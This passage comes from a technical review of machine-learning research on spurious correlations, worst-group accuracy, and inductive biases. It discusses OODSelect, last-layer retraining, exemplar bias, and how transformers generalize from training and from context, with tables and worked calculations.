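3. Fix a subset size *S* and search for the *S* examples that make the correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the subset as low as possible. Trying every subset would take far too long, so the method gives each example *j* a weight *s*ⱼ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually to minimize

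   correlation + *λ* × (*S* − sum of the weights)²

The second term, weighted by *λ*, keeps the size of the selection close to *S*. This search uses 60% of the models, and another 20% are used to choose among versions of the search. The reported correlation is measured on the remaining 20%.

On chest X-rays, where models judge whether an image shows any abnormality, the correlation fell from 0.86 on the full test set to −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images (77% of the total). In Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, it fell from 0.89 to −0.77 on a subset of 1,000 images (16%). PACS, which tests models on sketches after training on photographs, paintings and cartoons, yielded only a small subset with a weak negative correlation.

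The next table also gives the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less. VLCS contains photographs of five kinds of object from four collections.

| Data set | Full test set | Correlation, full set | Subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
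| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,000 | −0.77 | −0.22 |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| PACS | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 | −0.30 | +0.35 |

The paper gives two values for the 55,000 X-rays, −0.60 in a plot and −0.46 in its full table of results. The discrepancy matters little, because at 40,000 images the correlation is −0.97 and the rank correlation is −0.98.

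The rank correlations are a bigger problem. Salaudeen and colleagues write that their conclusions do not change when they use ranks, which is true for the X-rays and CivilComments. But the rank correlation is positive for PACS and hospital 5, so a minority of unusual models probably produced the negative result. For 1,000 Terra Incognita images, the rank correlation is too weak to count as negative by the paper's threshold of −0.3, although it reaches −0.54 on a subset of 1,500.

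### Does the search create the result?

Anyone who searches a dataset for a negative correlation will usually find one there. If one model is right on 90% of the images and another on 80%, and their errors are independent, the weaker model is right and the stronger one wrong on 8% of the images, so the ranking reverses on that subset.

Testing on separate models guards against this. If the selected images only reflected accidental errors of the models used in the search, new models would show the usual positive trend on those images. Related networks may share their errors, so Salaudeen and colleagues also ran the search on some architecture families and tested on others. The correlation on the X-rays weakened but remained negative.

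They also compared their subsets with two controls of the same size. Random subsets kept the positive correlation of the full set, at 0.84 for 55,000 X-rays, so a smaller test set does not explain the reversal. The other control used the images that the most models misclassified, to check whether OODSelect had simply found difficult or mislabelled images. The paper reports that the correlation on these images is near zero, but this is true only for some subset sizes.

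| Chest X-rays in the subset | OODSelect | Random | Most misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.93 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| 10,000 | −0.99 | 0.84 | −0.37 |
| 40,000 | −0.97 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 55,000 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The zero correlation for 1,000 images is probably uninformative, since we would expect exactly that if every model got all of these images wrong. The comparison at 40,000 images is much stronger evidence that OODSelect found something other than difficulty. On VLCS, however, the 800 most misclassified images have a correlation of −0.23, hardly different from OODSelect's −0.33.

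Mislabelled images could produce a negative correlation even without a spurious feature, because better models give the true answer more often, and that counts as an error when the recorded label is wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which can classify images from a description of the categories, without training them on the in-distribution data. On the selected subsets, the correlations for these models were positive, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. This counts against the mislabelling explanation, since wrong labels should have hurt the better vision-language models too. They warn against treating the result as evidence of robustness, because both sets of images were new to these models, or possibly both were in their training data.

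All these controls use the same test images for the search and the final measurement. The pattern extends to separate models, but the controls don't test whether it would appear in new X-rays from the same hospital. A further control would be to run the search on in-distribution test images. If it found equally large subsets there, the reversal would not depend on a distribution shift.

The correlation also doesn't show how much accuracy the better models lose. It measures how consistently accuracy falls, so a decline from 80.5% to 80.0% across the models could produce the same correlation as a decline from 80% to 60%. On the X-rays, the correlation changes sign when the search removes 23% of the images, so better models improve on those images by enough to outweigh any decline on the rest.

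### Which feature did the models use?

OODSelect finds examples but doesn't identify the features that models rely on. One would expect a negative correlation if the better models rely more on something that fails on the selected images, but the matrix of right and wrong answers doesn't show what that is.

For the X-rays, Salaudeen and colleagues looked for clues in the patients' records. The selected images had almost the same share of patients without abnormalities as the full set (39% and 38%), so the search had not simply collected one label. Several other attributes differed, including sex, race and the presence of support devices such as tubes. The label "Pleural Other", for unusual conditions of the lining of the lungs, applied to 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set. (The second figure is hard to believe, since it would cover nearly every patient with any abnormality.)

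The MIT EECS account *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that models with better overall diagnostic performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest cavity. But a higher share of such patients in the subset where these models did worse is only indirect evidence for this. Direct evidence would be the models' accuracy on all patients with each condition. Even that would not show which feature the models relied on, because a condition can coincide with a different scanner, a different posture or a tube.

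Most of the other data sets have no such records. In Terra Incognita, the excluded photographs include bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight, while the selected ones include partly hidden bobcats and infrared images. This difference is consistent with relying on daylight, but also with relying on seeing the whole animal. Salaudeen and colleagues also asked AI models to describe how the selected images differed from the rest, and found the answers inconsistent. One of the suggested differences for VLCS was "x-ray or radiographic", although its categories are birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people.

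## Does worst-group accuracy show what a learner assumes?

Unlike OODSelect, worst-group accuracy requires someone to name a distractor in advance, so a low score looks like direct evidence that the learner is biased toward that distractor. The best case for this reading is *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), by Shiori Sagawa, Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues, who inferred from errors on minority groups that large models are biased toward solutions that require memorizing few training examples.

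### A preference for memorizing less

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues trained models of increasing size and weighted the examples so that every group counted equally in the training loss. For CelebA, they widened a small image network to up to 96 times its original width. For Waterbirds, they passed the images through a fixed pretrained network, formed between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of its outputs, and trained only a linear classifier on these combinations.

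| Worst-group accuracy | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smallest network | 87.6% | 74.4% |
| CelebA, large networks | 100% | below 40% |
| Waterbirds, 90 combinations | 82.3% | 73.4% |
| Waterbirds, large models | 100% | 57.6% at best |

Average accuracy rose with model size, while worst-group accuracy fell. A small model cannot fit every example, so the weighting forces it to find a pattern that works for all groups. A large model could have used the same pattern and memorized the exceptions, but it fitted the minority examples in a way that did not generalize to new ones. Both solutions have zero training error, so only inductive bias can explain why the large model learned the second.

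To identify the bias, the researchers made artificial data in which the groups differ only in whether a spurious attribute matches the label. The attribute matches in 90% of the 3,000 examples. The spurious features are almost free of noise, while the core features, which carry the true label, are very noisy. A model that relies on the spurious features therefore gets 2,700 examples right and has to memorize the other 300. Noise makes the core features misleading for about 16% of all examples, so a model that relies on them has to memorize about 480. Large models relied on the spurious features. When the groups were equal in size, relying on the spurious features would have required memorizing 1,500 examples, and large models did better on the worst group than small ones.

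A proof for linear classifiers makes the idea precise. The classifier has a list of weights *w* for one core feature, one spurious feature and many noise features. If there are enough noise features, training converges (up to scale) to the smallest weights that classify every example correctly with some margin:

minimize ‖*w*‖² subject to *y*ᵢ(*w* · *x*ᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example *i*

Here *y*ᵢ is +1 or −1. The noise features of each example act as a fingerprint. By adding weight along one fingerprint, the classifier can correct its answer on that example and leave its other answers almost unchanged. Every such correction makes ‖*w*‖² larger. With *n* training examples, *n*min of them in minority groups, and noise of strength *σ*², the two pure strategies compare as follows, where *a*, *b* and *c* are constants:

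- some classifier that ignores the core feature has ‖*w*‖² ≤ *a* + *b* *n*min / *σ*²
- every classifier that ignores the spurious feature has ‖*w*‖² ≥ *c* *n* / *σ*²

If the minority is a small enough share of the data, the spurious feature gives the smaller weights. Under the full theorem, worst-group accuracy is then at most one third, although a classifier without noise features can exceed three quarters. The theorem's conditions are extreme, since majority examples must outnumber minority ones by at least 2,000 to one, compared with about 19 to one in Waterbirds.

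The account also predicts that throwing away majority examples should help, because it makes the core feature easier to use. The researchers cut every group down to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of CelebA and 4.6% of Waterbirds. A large network trained on the remaining CelebA examples reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.9%, ten points above the best small network trained on all the data with example weights, and its average accuracy was about the same.

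This is strong evidence that group sizes matter, but weaker evidence for the memorization account. Once all groups are the same size, the background no longer predicts the label, so a learner gains little by using it, whatever its bias. Measuring worst-group accuracy showed only that large models fail on groups they had fitted perfectly in training. The memorization account came from artificial data with known noise and from the proof. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues also mention a rival explanation, that a large model may avoid the core feature because that feature is more complex, which could lower worst-group accuracy in the same way.

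How worst-group accuracy changes with model size also depends on the training method. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) varied the depth and width of several kinds of network trained with ERM, without group weights. Larger models never did worse on the worst group, and larger pretrained models did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. These results don't necessarily contradict the 2020 account. If a larger pretrained network recognizes birds more reliably, relying on the bird leaves fewer examples to memorize, so the same bias could make worst-group accuracy rise with model size in one experiment and fall in another.

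### Equal correlations, different behaviour

People often summarize a benchmark's training data by the strength of its spurious correlation and treat the worst-group score as a model's sensitivity to it. Dasgupta and colleagues found that the correlation leaves out too much. In the dax example, let *p*₀ be the share of feps that are circles and *p*₁ the share of daxes that are circles. If the two classes are equally common, the correlation between colour and shape has size

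|*p*₀ − *p*₁| / (2√(*m*(1 − *m*)))

where *m* = (*p*₀ + *p*₁)/2 is the share of circles among all the objects. Partial exposure has *p*₀ = 0.5 and *p*₁ = 0, so *m* is 0.25 and the correlation is 0.5 / (2 × 0.433), or 0.58. A training set with *p*₀ = 0.825 and *p*₁ = 0.25 has *m* = 0.5375, and its correlation is 0.575 / (2 × 0.499), which is also 0.58. The two sets look quite different:

| | Green diamonds | Green circles | Purple diamonds | Purple circles |
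|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 50% | none | 25% | 25% |
| (0.825, 0.25) | 37.5% | 12.5% | 8.75% | 41.25% |

Dasgupta and colleagues trained networks on CelebA photographs arranged in both ways, with pairs of attributes such as "wearing lipstick" and "mouth open" in place of colour and shape. They compared accuracy on the equivalent of the green circle with accuracy after zero-shot training. Partial exposure lowered accuracy for many pairs of attributes, but with the second set the difference was close to zero. They found the same pattern in a simpler task with points on a plane, where accuracy recovered along a line of training sets that all had a correlation of 0.58.

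But a quarter of the daxes in the second set are green circles, so a network trained on it has seen the tested combination and does not have to extrapolate. The experiment shows that a correlation does not fully describe the training data, but it does not hold coverage fixed.

If there are no green circles in training, *p*₁ is zero and the formula reduces to √(*m*/(1 − *m*)), which has a different value for every *m*. With balanced classes, each correlation therefore belongs to exactly one training set without green circles, so no experiment of this form could change the training set and keep the same correlation without adding some. Dasgupta and colleagues designed their measures of feature-level and exemplar bias around a different comparison, which can separate a preference for one feature from a tendency to generalize by overall similarity.

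### Learning the bird but going by the background

Most of an image classifier's layers turn the picture into a list of numbers, and the last layer combines these numbers with weights to produce a score for each label. A network may fail on waterbirds in forests, and so have low worst-group accuracy, either because the numbers contain too little information about the bird or because the last layer gives too much weight to the background.

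In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) distinguished the two by training networks on several versions of Waterbirds and testing each network twice, once on ordinary pictures and once on pictures of the same kind of birds against a plain grey background.

| Training data | Worst group, ordinary pictures | Worst group, grey background |
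|---|---|---|
| Backgrounds unrelated to the label | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% of backgrounds match the label | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% of backgrounds match the label | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row never trained on a bird against a mismatched background, yet it recognized birds almost as well as the others once the background was removed. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for a picture is roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, so a large background score can outweigh the bird's score on a mismatched picture. The last row shows that a network trained on birds without backgrounds can still do badly on ordinary pictures, presumably because forests and lakes are new to it.

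Networks with no pretraining gave similar results. In the Dominoes data sets, the top half of each image is a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half, which defines the label, shows something harder to classify, such as a coat or a dress. When the top half matched the label in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 0%, so the networks relied entirely on the digit. Yet a simple classifier trained on the networks' internal activations could identify the bottom half with high accuracy when it showed digits or clothing. It did less well with photographs of cars and trucks, which are much harder to tell apart than a 0 and a 1.

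If the features contain the information, deep feature reweighting (DFR) should be able to recover it by refitting only the last layer on group-balanced data. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues used DFR to examine what group DRO improves.

| Waterbirds, worst group | Before refitting | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8% | 91.1% |
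| Group DRO, stopped early | 90.6% | 90.0% |

Refitting the last layer eliminated group DRO's advantage of about 22 points over ERM. Across six data sets, no group-based training method beat ERM by more than one or two points after refitting. Refitting did not improve the best group DRO models, whose advantage was almost entirely in the last layer.

But some of the bird recognition comes from pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues refitted the last layer of a network that had been pretrained on ordinary photographs and never trained on Waterbirds, and its worst-group accuracy reached 88.2%. Training the whole network on Waterbirds first raised this only to 92.9%. With random starting weights instead of pretraining, the figure was 56%. One of the larger pretraining datasets contains many of the same bird species.

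Refitting also brings in new evidence, since the held-out data contain many more counterexamples to the background rule. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the gain comes from this evidence. Earlier work had found that refitting helped even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data, which suggested the procedure itself favoured better rules. Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both the training and held-out data. Refitting clearly beat ERM only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data, and it did worse when they were less balanced. They concluded that earlier methods had improved the balance indirectly, for example by giving more weight to examples the first model got wrong.

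So a low score before refitting shows that the learner weighted the background heavily given the original data, but not that it failed to learn to recognize the bird. Failure to recover the right feature from the last layer does not prove that either. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, observed that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer, and they improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by using features from all the layers.

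Worst-group accuracy can be raised without retraining. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) splits a trained network's internal activity into a small number of patterns. The method gives high scores to patterns that would have to appear to correct a missed example of a class and disappear to correct a false alarm. Switching off the highest-scoring patterns raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.4 on CelebA.

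On Waterbirds, the identified patterns clearly tracked the background. On CelebA, they were only weakly related to gender, with an average correlation of 0.16 and none above 0.4. Grouping by gender had exposed a weakness, but the network may have relied on something that only partly coincides with gender. A low score for blond men is therefore uncertain evidence that a model uses gender itself.

### Groups that are harder anyway

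Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues use artificial data in which the groups would be equally difficult without the spurious attribute. They note that real groups can differ in other ways, such as how many of their labels are wrong (a known problem in Waterbirds).

One way to estimate how hard a group is in itself is to remove the distractor. In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained and tested a network on the birds alone. Its worst-group accuracy was 85.6%, compared with 64.9% for ERM on the full pictures, so about 14 of the 35 points of error remained without the background. The equivalent figures from Kirichenko and colleagues are 95.5% and 73.8%, which leave fewer than 5 of 26 points. In both comparisons, the background accounts for about 21 points of error, but a reader who saw only the two ERM scores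 would think that one network relied on backgrounds much more than the other.

Several of the methods Liu and colleagues tested scored above 85.6% on the full pictures, which they suspect reflects overfitting to the benchmark. Another possible explanation is that the training data for the network trained on birds alone still had three times as many landbirds as waterbirds, an imbalance that many of these methods correct.

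Comparing waterbirds on land with waterbirds on water also removes much of the difference in difficulty, because the same kinds of bird appear in both groups. This difference is harder to remove in CelebA, where blond men and blond women are different people and annotators may label one group less consistently than the other.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, measure reliance on the distractor in a way that doesn't depend on how hard the main task is. Their measure *C* is the covariance between a picture's original label and the model's output after the main object is replaced with one from another, randomly chosen picture. For example, if the boat in a picture of blue water is replaced and the output still tends to correlate with the label "boat", the background must be responsible. *C* is zero for a model that ignores the background,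 however poorly it recognizes boats.

They also relate *C* to the error on pictures whose objects and backgrounds are paired at random. If outputs and true values both have an average of zero and a variance of one, then

average squared error ≥ 2 − 2√(1 − *C*²)

With *C* = 0.6, for example, the error is at least 0.4, so heavy reliance on the distractor guarantees poor performance. With *C* = 0, the bound is zero but the error could still be large, so poor performance does not imply that the model relies on the distractor. Computing *C* requires swapping the object while keeping the background, which is easy with pasted birds and much harder with faces.

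### A few counterexamples or none

On most of these benchmarks, the training data includes a few minority examples, and a model that scores poorly has learned too little from them rather than made the wrong assumption without evidence. Liu and colleagues compared the usual Waterbirds with a version that has no minority examples, so every training picture follows the background rule.

| Worst-group accuracy | 95% correlation | 100% correlation |
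|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.9% | 46.4% |
| Equal weight for every group | 89.3% | 56.4% |
| Group DRO | 87.2% | 56.5% |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | 89.7% | 48.2% |
| SupER | 84.4% | 79.7% |

At 95%, the three methods that use group labels beat ERM by 22 to 25 points. At 100%, they beat it by only 2 to 10 points, because they no longer have any counterexamples to emphasize. Their high scores on the standard benchmark mostly show that they make good use of its 240 counterexample pictures.

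SupER, Liu and colleagues' own method, does well in both columns because it also draws on an existing model that connects pictures with words. It uses that model to find the parts of each picture that match "bird", and steers its classifier towards them. Some extra information of this kind is necessary because the 100% version is a cue-conflict set. As Liu and colleagues point out, the same pictures and numerical labels could also be used to train a background classifier.

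With no counterexamples in training, worst-group accuracy on this version is more informative about inductive bias than the standard score is. ERM's 46.4% is still hard to interpret. A network that used only the background would score 0%, and one that used only the bird would score about 83%, which is what Liu and colleagues got for this version with the backgrounds removed. The actual networks fell between the two and varied a lot, with a standard deviation between runs of 6.9 points, compared with 1.5 at 95% correlation. Kirichenko and colleagues' score of 38.4% is also in between. The 0% on Dominoes is much clearer evidence of a preference, because following the digit is almost the only way to get that score.

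### Where the metric is enough

Sagawa and colleagues designed their 2019 method to guarantee performance on any mixture of known groups, and worst-group accuracy measures that. It doesn't also reveal a learner's assumptions, but it doesn't need to for this purpose. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a model can detect a collapsed lung in patients who do not yet have a chest tube. If accuracy on those patients is low, the hospital should not use the model, whether the network never learned to recognize a collapsed lung, gave too much weight to the tube, or had harder cases to judge. Hill and colleagues likewise recommend the metric when performance on minority groups is critical.

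To repair the model or predict how it will handle an untested combination, someone needs to know why it failed. A low score is a poor guide to that, for the reasons above. A high score is more informative. A model that classifies 93% of the birds correctly in every group cannot be relying mainly on the background, at least on pictures like those in the test. But if it learned not to rely on the background from counterexamples in the training data, its score does not show which feature it would have relied on without them.

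## Can feature preference be separated from the way features are combined?

A network that labels the green circle a "fep" may have learned shape more easily than colour, or it may classify new objects by their overall similarity to the training examples. Dasgupta and colleagues designed their three training sets to measure these tendencies separately. Feature-level bias is a preference for one feature over another when both predict the label equally well. Exemplar bias is a tendency to generalize by overall similarity to training examples, and rule bias is a tendency to use the fewest features that separate the classes.

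### The protocol

1. Choose two features with two values each, and let one of them (the discriminant) define the label.
2. Hold out one combination, such as green circles.
3. Train models on the cue-conflict, zero-shot and partial-exposure sets, with the same number of examples and the same balance of labels in each.
4. Test every model on the held-out combination, and average the accuracy over many runs.

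Two subtractions then give the measures:

feature-level bias = cue-conflict accuracy − 0.5

exemplar bias = zero-shot accuracy − partial-exposure accuracy

Feature-level bias is −0.5 for a learner that always follows the distractor and 0.5 for one that always follows the discriminant. Exemplar bias is zero for a purely rule-based learner and positive for one that relies on similarity.

The partial-exposure set differs from the zero-shot set only in that purple circles replace half of the purple diamonds. A learner with the rule "green things are daxes" already classifies purple circles correctly, so it doesn't need to change its rule. The purple circles strongly affect a learner that relies on similarity, because they have the same shape as the green circle but the opposite label.

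A small calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose a learner multiplies similarity by 0.2 for each feature on which two objects differ, and answers "dax" with a probability equal to the daxes' share of the total similarity. After zero-shot training, that probability is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.04), or 83%, for the green circle. After partial exposure, it is

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.04) = 62.5%

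The exemplar bias is therefore 0.21. The last two rows of the next table change only how much each feature counts. A difference in the more important feature multiplies similarity by 0.05, and a difference in the other by 0.4.

| Learner | Cue conflict | Zero shot | Partial exposure | Feature-level bias | Exemplar bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, no preferred feature | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
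| Similarity, features count equally | 50% | 83% | 63% | 0 | 0.21 |
| Similarity, shape counts more | 11% | 71% | 19% | −0.39 | 0.52 |
| Similarity, colour counts more | 89% | 95% | 92% | 0.39 | 0.03 |

All three similarity learners combine features the same way, but their exemplar bias ranges from 0.03 to 0.52. The subtraction does not fully separate feature preference from the way features are combined, so exemplar bias is easiest to interpret when feature-level bias is close to zero.

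### Learners with a known bias

Dasgupta and colleagues first tried the protocol on points in a plane, where horizontal position defined the label and vertical position was the distractor. The two directions were equivalent, so there was no basis for a feature preference, and cue-conflict accuracy was at chance.

A linear classifier, which can only draw a straight boundary, had no exemplar bias. Adding the product of the two coordinates as a feature produced a clear exemplar bias. A penalty on the squares of the weights reduced this bias, and a penalty on their absolute values, which pushes unnecessary weights to zero, removed it.

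Gaussian processes predict from similarity to the training points, and a setting called the length scale determines how quickly similarity fades with distance. Their exemplar bias was high and grew as the length scale shortened. Small neural networks fell between the linear classifier and the Gaussian process. Widening a network's single hidden layer from 2 to 16 units increased its exemplar bias, but arranging 16 units in four layers made no further difference.

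The measure therefore tracks behaviour as intended, but it does not identify the mechanism. A Gaussian process with a long length scale behaves much like a rule-based learner, although it still predicts by comparing examples. In *Exemplars in Disguise*, Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026) found a similar problem with a test of whether language models learn classes of verbs before they learn how individual verbs are used. They applied the test to a simulated learner that stores each verb separately and shares no information between verbs. In 85% of runs, the learner appeared to learn the classes first.

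### Film reviews

Dasgupta and colleagues ran a test on real text, using film reviews from IMDb. The label was whether a review was positive or negative, and the distractor was whether it contained the word "film", which is about equally common in both kinds. They trained a small LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, and kept only the runs that reached 80% accuracy on validation data.

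| Training set | Accuracy on the held-out reviews |
|---|---|
| Cue conflict | 19.7% |
| Zero shot | 84% |
| Partial exposure | 30.1% |

Feature-level bias is 0.197 − 0.5, or about −0.3. When "film" and sentiment predicted the label equally well, the network followed "film" about four times in five. Exemplar bias is 0.84 − 0.301, or about 0.54.

The zero-shot result shows that the network could recognize sentiment in reviews containing "film" when the word was absent from its training data. With partial exposure, "film" appeared in the training data, but only in reviews of the opposite sentiment, and the network misclassified most of the held-out reviews.

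The networks in this experiment must also have learned something about sentiment, because a network that used only the word "film" would get 75% of the partial-exposure examples right, which is below the 80% cutoff. But their exemplar bias of 0.54 probably overstates how much they relied on similarity, because their strong preference for "film" also lowered partial-exposure accuracy. Their results resemble the row of the earlier table where shape counts more.

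### Faces, and the benefit of discarding data

The CelebA experiments used six pairs of attributes and networks of many depths and widths. Feature-level bias varied widely between pairs. For example, networks learned "male" more easily than "high cheekbones", but learned "mouth open" and "wearing lipstick" about equally easily.

Partial exposure never gave significantly better accuracy than zero-shot training, and often gave worse accuracy. Exemplar bias was related to feature-level bias across the pairs, as the calculation above suggests. But the fitted line still predicted a positive exemplar bias for a pair with no feature-level bias, so a preference for the easier feature cannot explain the whole effect. This is the best evidence that the protocol measures two different biases.

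Neither depth nor width affected exemplar bias in these networks, unlike the vulnerability to spurious correlations that Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues had measured on the same data set.

If a network does better after zero-shot training than after partial exposure, removing a whole cell of training data should help it. Dasgupta and colleagues tested this by leaving all examples of blond men out of the training data.

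| Task | Discarded cell | Accuracy on blond men, cell included | Accuracy on blond men, cell discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize gender | Blond women | 60.2% | 75.1% |
| Recognize blond hair | Dark-haired men | 49.8% | 68.2% |

In the second task, a network trained only on women recognized blond hair on men better than one also trained on dark-haired men. The extra photographs were correctly labelled, but they linked being male to not being blond.

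The comparison keeps the total number of photographs fixed by replacing the discarded ones with others. For hair colour, discarding a cell in practice need not leave less data either. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists 22,880 blond women in CelebA's training set. They have to make up half of the training examples with or without the dark-haired men, so either set can have at most 45,760 photographs.

Discarding a cell is a remedy for combinations that are entirely missing from the training data. CelebA's training data includes some blond men, and methods that use them score well above 68%, though with larger, pretrained networks. Anyone who discards a cell should also check accuracy on that cell, since the model no longer trains on it.

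The usual practice of cutting every group to the same size works differently. In *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) explain it for linear classifiers that place the boundary midway between the closest examples of two classes. A larger class tends to have more extreme examples, which push the boundary towards the smaller class. With normally distributed data, the most extreme of 10,000 examples lies on average about 3.85 standard deviations from the centre, and the most extreme of 100 about 2.51, so the boundary shifts by half the difference, or 0.67 standard deviations. Making the classes equal in size removes the shift. In the experiment with blond men the classes were already equal in size, so this mechanism can hardly explain the gain.

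### Why memorizing combinations matters

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, offer a more relevant explanation. They study kernel models, which predict from fixed measures of similarity and approximate some neural networks. For an object with two features, they prove that the model's score on a training example has the form

score = value of colour + value of shape + value of the combination

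The last term lets the model memorize any set of labels. It is zero for an unseen combination, so the score of an unseen green circle is the value of "green" plus the value of "circle". Training finds the smallest weights that fit the data, and these usually split the score of each training example across all three terms. The score of a new combination therefore lacks the part that the last term supplied in training, which Lippl and Stachenfeld call a memorization leak.

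To calculate the effect in the dax example, let the correct score be 1 for a dax and −1 for a fep, and suppose that colour and shape each account for 0.4 of an object's similarity to itself and their combination for 0.2. The green circle then scores 0.67 after zero-shot training and 0.47 after partial exposure. Both scores are on the dax side of the boundary, but the second is closer to it.

If shape counts for more, with shares of 0.1 for colour, 0.7 for shape and 0.2 for the combination, the scores become 0.33 and −0.15. This example goes slightly beyond the theory, which treats all features alike. The model now answers correctly after zero-shot training and wrongly after partial exposure, much as the film-review network did. If the combination's share is zero, both scores are exactly 1, however unequal the shares of colour and shape are. In this model, a preference for shape makes the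 error worse but cannot cause it without some memorization of combinations.

Lippl and Stachenfeld found the leak in three kinds of image network too. They trained the networks to add the values of two pictures and tested them on new pairs. The predicted sums were too close to zero by a roughly constant factor, and the error was smaller when the networks trained on more pairs. The error was larger when two digits were placed closer together, which made one type of network represent them more as a unit.

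### Transformers, in training and in context

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, learn during training by changing their weights. They can also learn from examples in the prompt without changing their weights, which is called in-context learning. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) applied partial exposure to both kinds of learning.

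One experiment used artificial stimuli made from two lists of numbers, one per feature, so that neither feature was easier to learn. Small transformers that learned the partial-exposure examples through training always followed the rule on the held-out combination. Other transformers were first trained to learn new categories from a prompt, then given the same kind of examples in a prompt. These models gave the two competing labels about equally often, as a learner that relies on similarity would. They rarely chose a third label that also appeared in the prompt, which suggests that they were not guessing at random.

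Chan and colleagues tested pretrained language models on coloured shapes described in words. They first measured each model's preference in a control where both features predicted the label equally well, because the models might already prefer one feature. They then measured how far partial exposure moved each model's answers towards the predictive feature. The answers moved part of the way in a model with 70 billion parameters, less in one with 7 billion, and hardly at all in one with 1 billion. Pretraining on prompts that required rules also made small transformers generalise from context by rules, so the architecture does not fix the contrast between generalising from weights and from context.

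Later experiments complicate the contrast further. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same facts either through further training (fine-tuning) or in the prompt (in-context learning). After fine-tuning on names followed by descriptions, the model almost never produced the right name from a description, but it almost always did when the facts were in the prompt. In-context learning also did better on new combinations of invented mathematical rules. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, taught artificial grammars to 18 open models and compared the probabilities they gave to different strings. The two ways of learning produced similar patterns while the models had only partly learned a grammar, but different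 patterns as the models became more proficient.

Learning through weights does not always produce rules either. *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) trained transformers on arithmetic problems after removing a square block of neighbouring number pairs from the training data. More than 95% of the problems remained, which was enough for perfect accuracy when the same number were removed at random. But accuracy collapsed inside the block, where the models had no similar training problems to draw on.

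Small transformers can still infer a rule when similarity to the training examples suggests the wrong answer. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained them to predict rows of ones and zeros, where each cell's next value depends on whether it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of ones. Gray hid the outcome for one of the eight possible neighbourhoods. Changing any single cell reverses the outcome, so the most similar neighbourhoods all suggest the wrong answer. With longer training, 47 of 60 runs recovered the missing outcome. But the models had indirect evidence, because a wrong guess caused errors in later rows that they did train on. The data therefore determined the answer, so the experiment shows that the models can infer a rule, but not whether they prefer rules when the data leave the choice open.

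### Feature preferences in a prompt

Feature-level bias is simpler to measure with in-context learning, because it needs only an ambiguous prompt. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, prompted two versions of GPT-3 with sixteen examples in which two features predicted the label equally well. Both versions strongly preferred sentiment to features such as a review's length or whether it contained the word "food", whereas the LSTM had preferred "film" to sentiment. Pretraining on large amounts of text probably made sentiment much easier for GPT-3 to use.

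On tasks with pairs of sentences, the original GPT-3 tended to rely on shallow features such as shared words, while the version trained to follow instructions relied more on meaning. Adding explanations to the examples raised the instruction-trained version's average use of the alternative feature from 30.5% to 64.3%. But strong preferences were hard to change, and this version kept classifying by sentiment even when instructions or additional examples pointed to punctuation.

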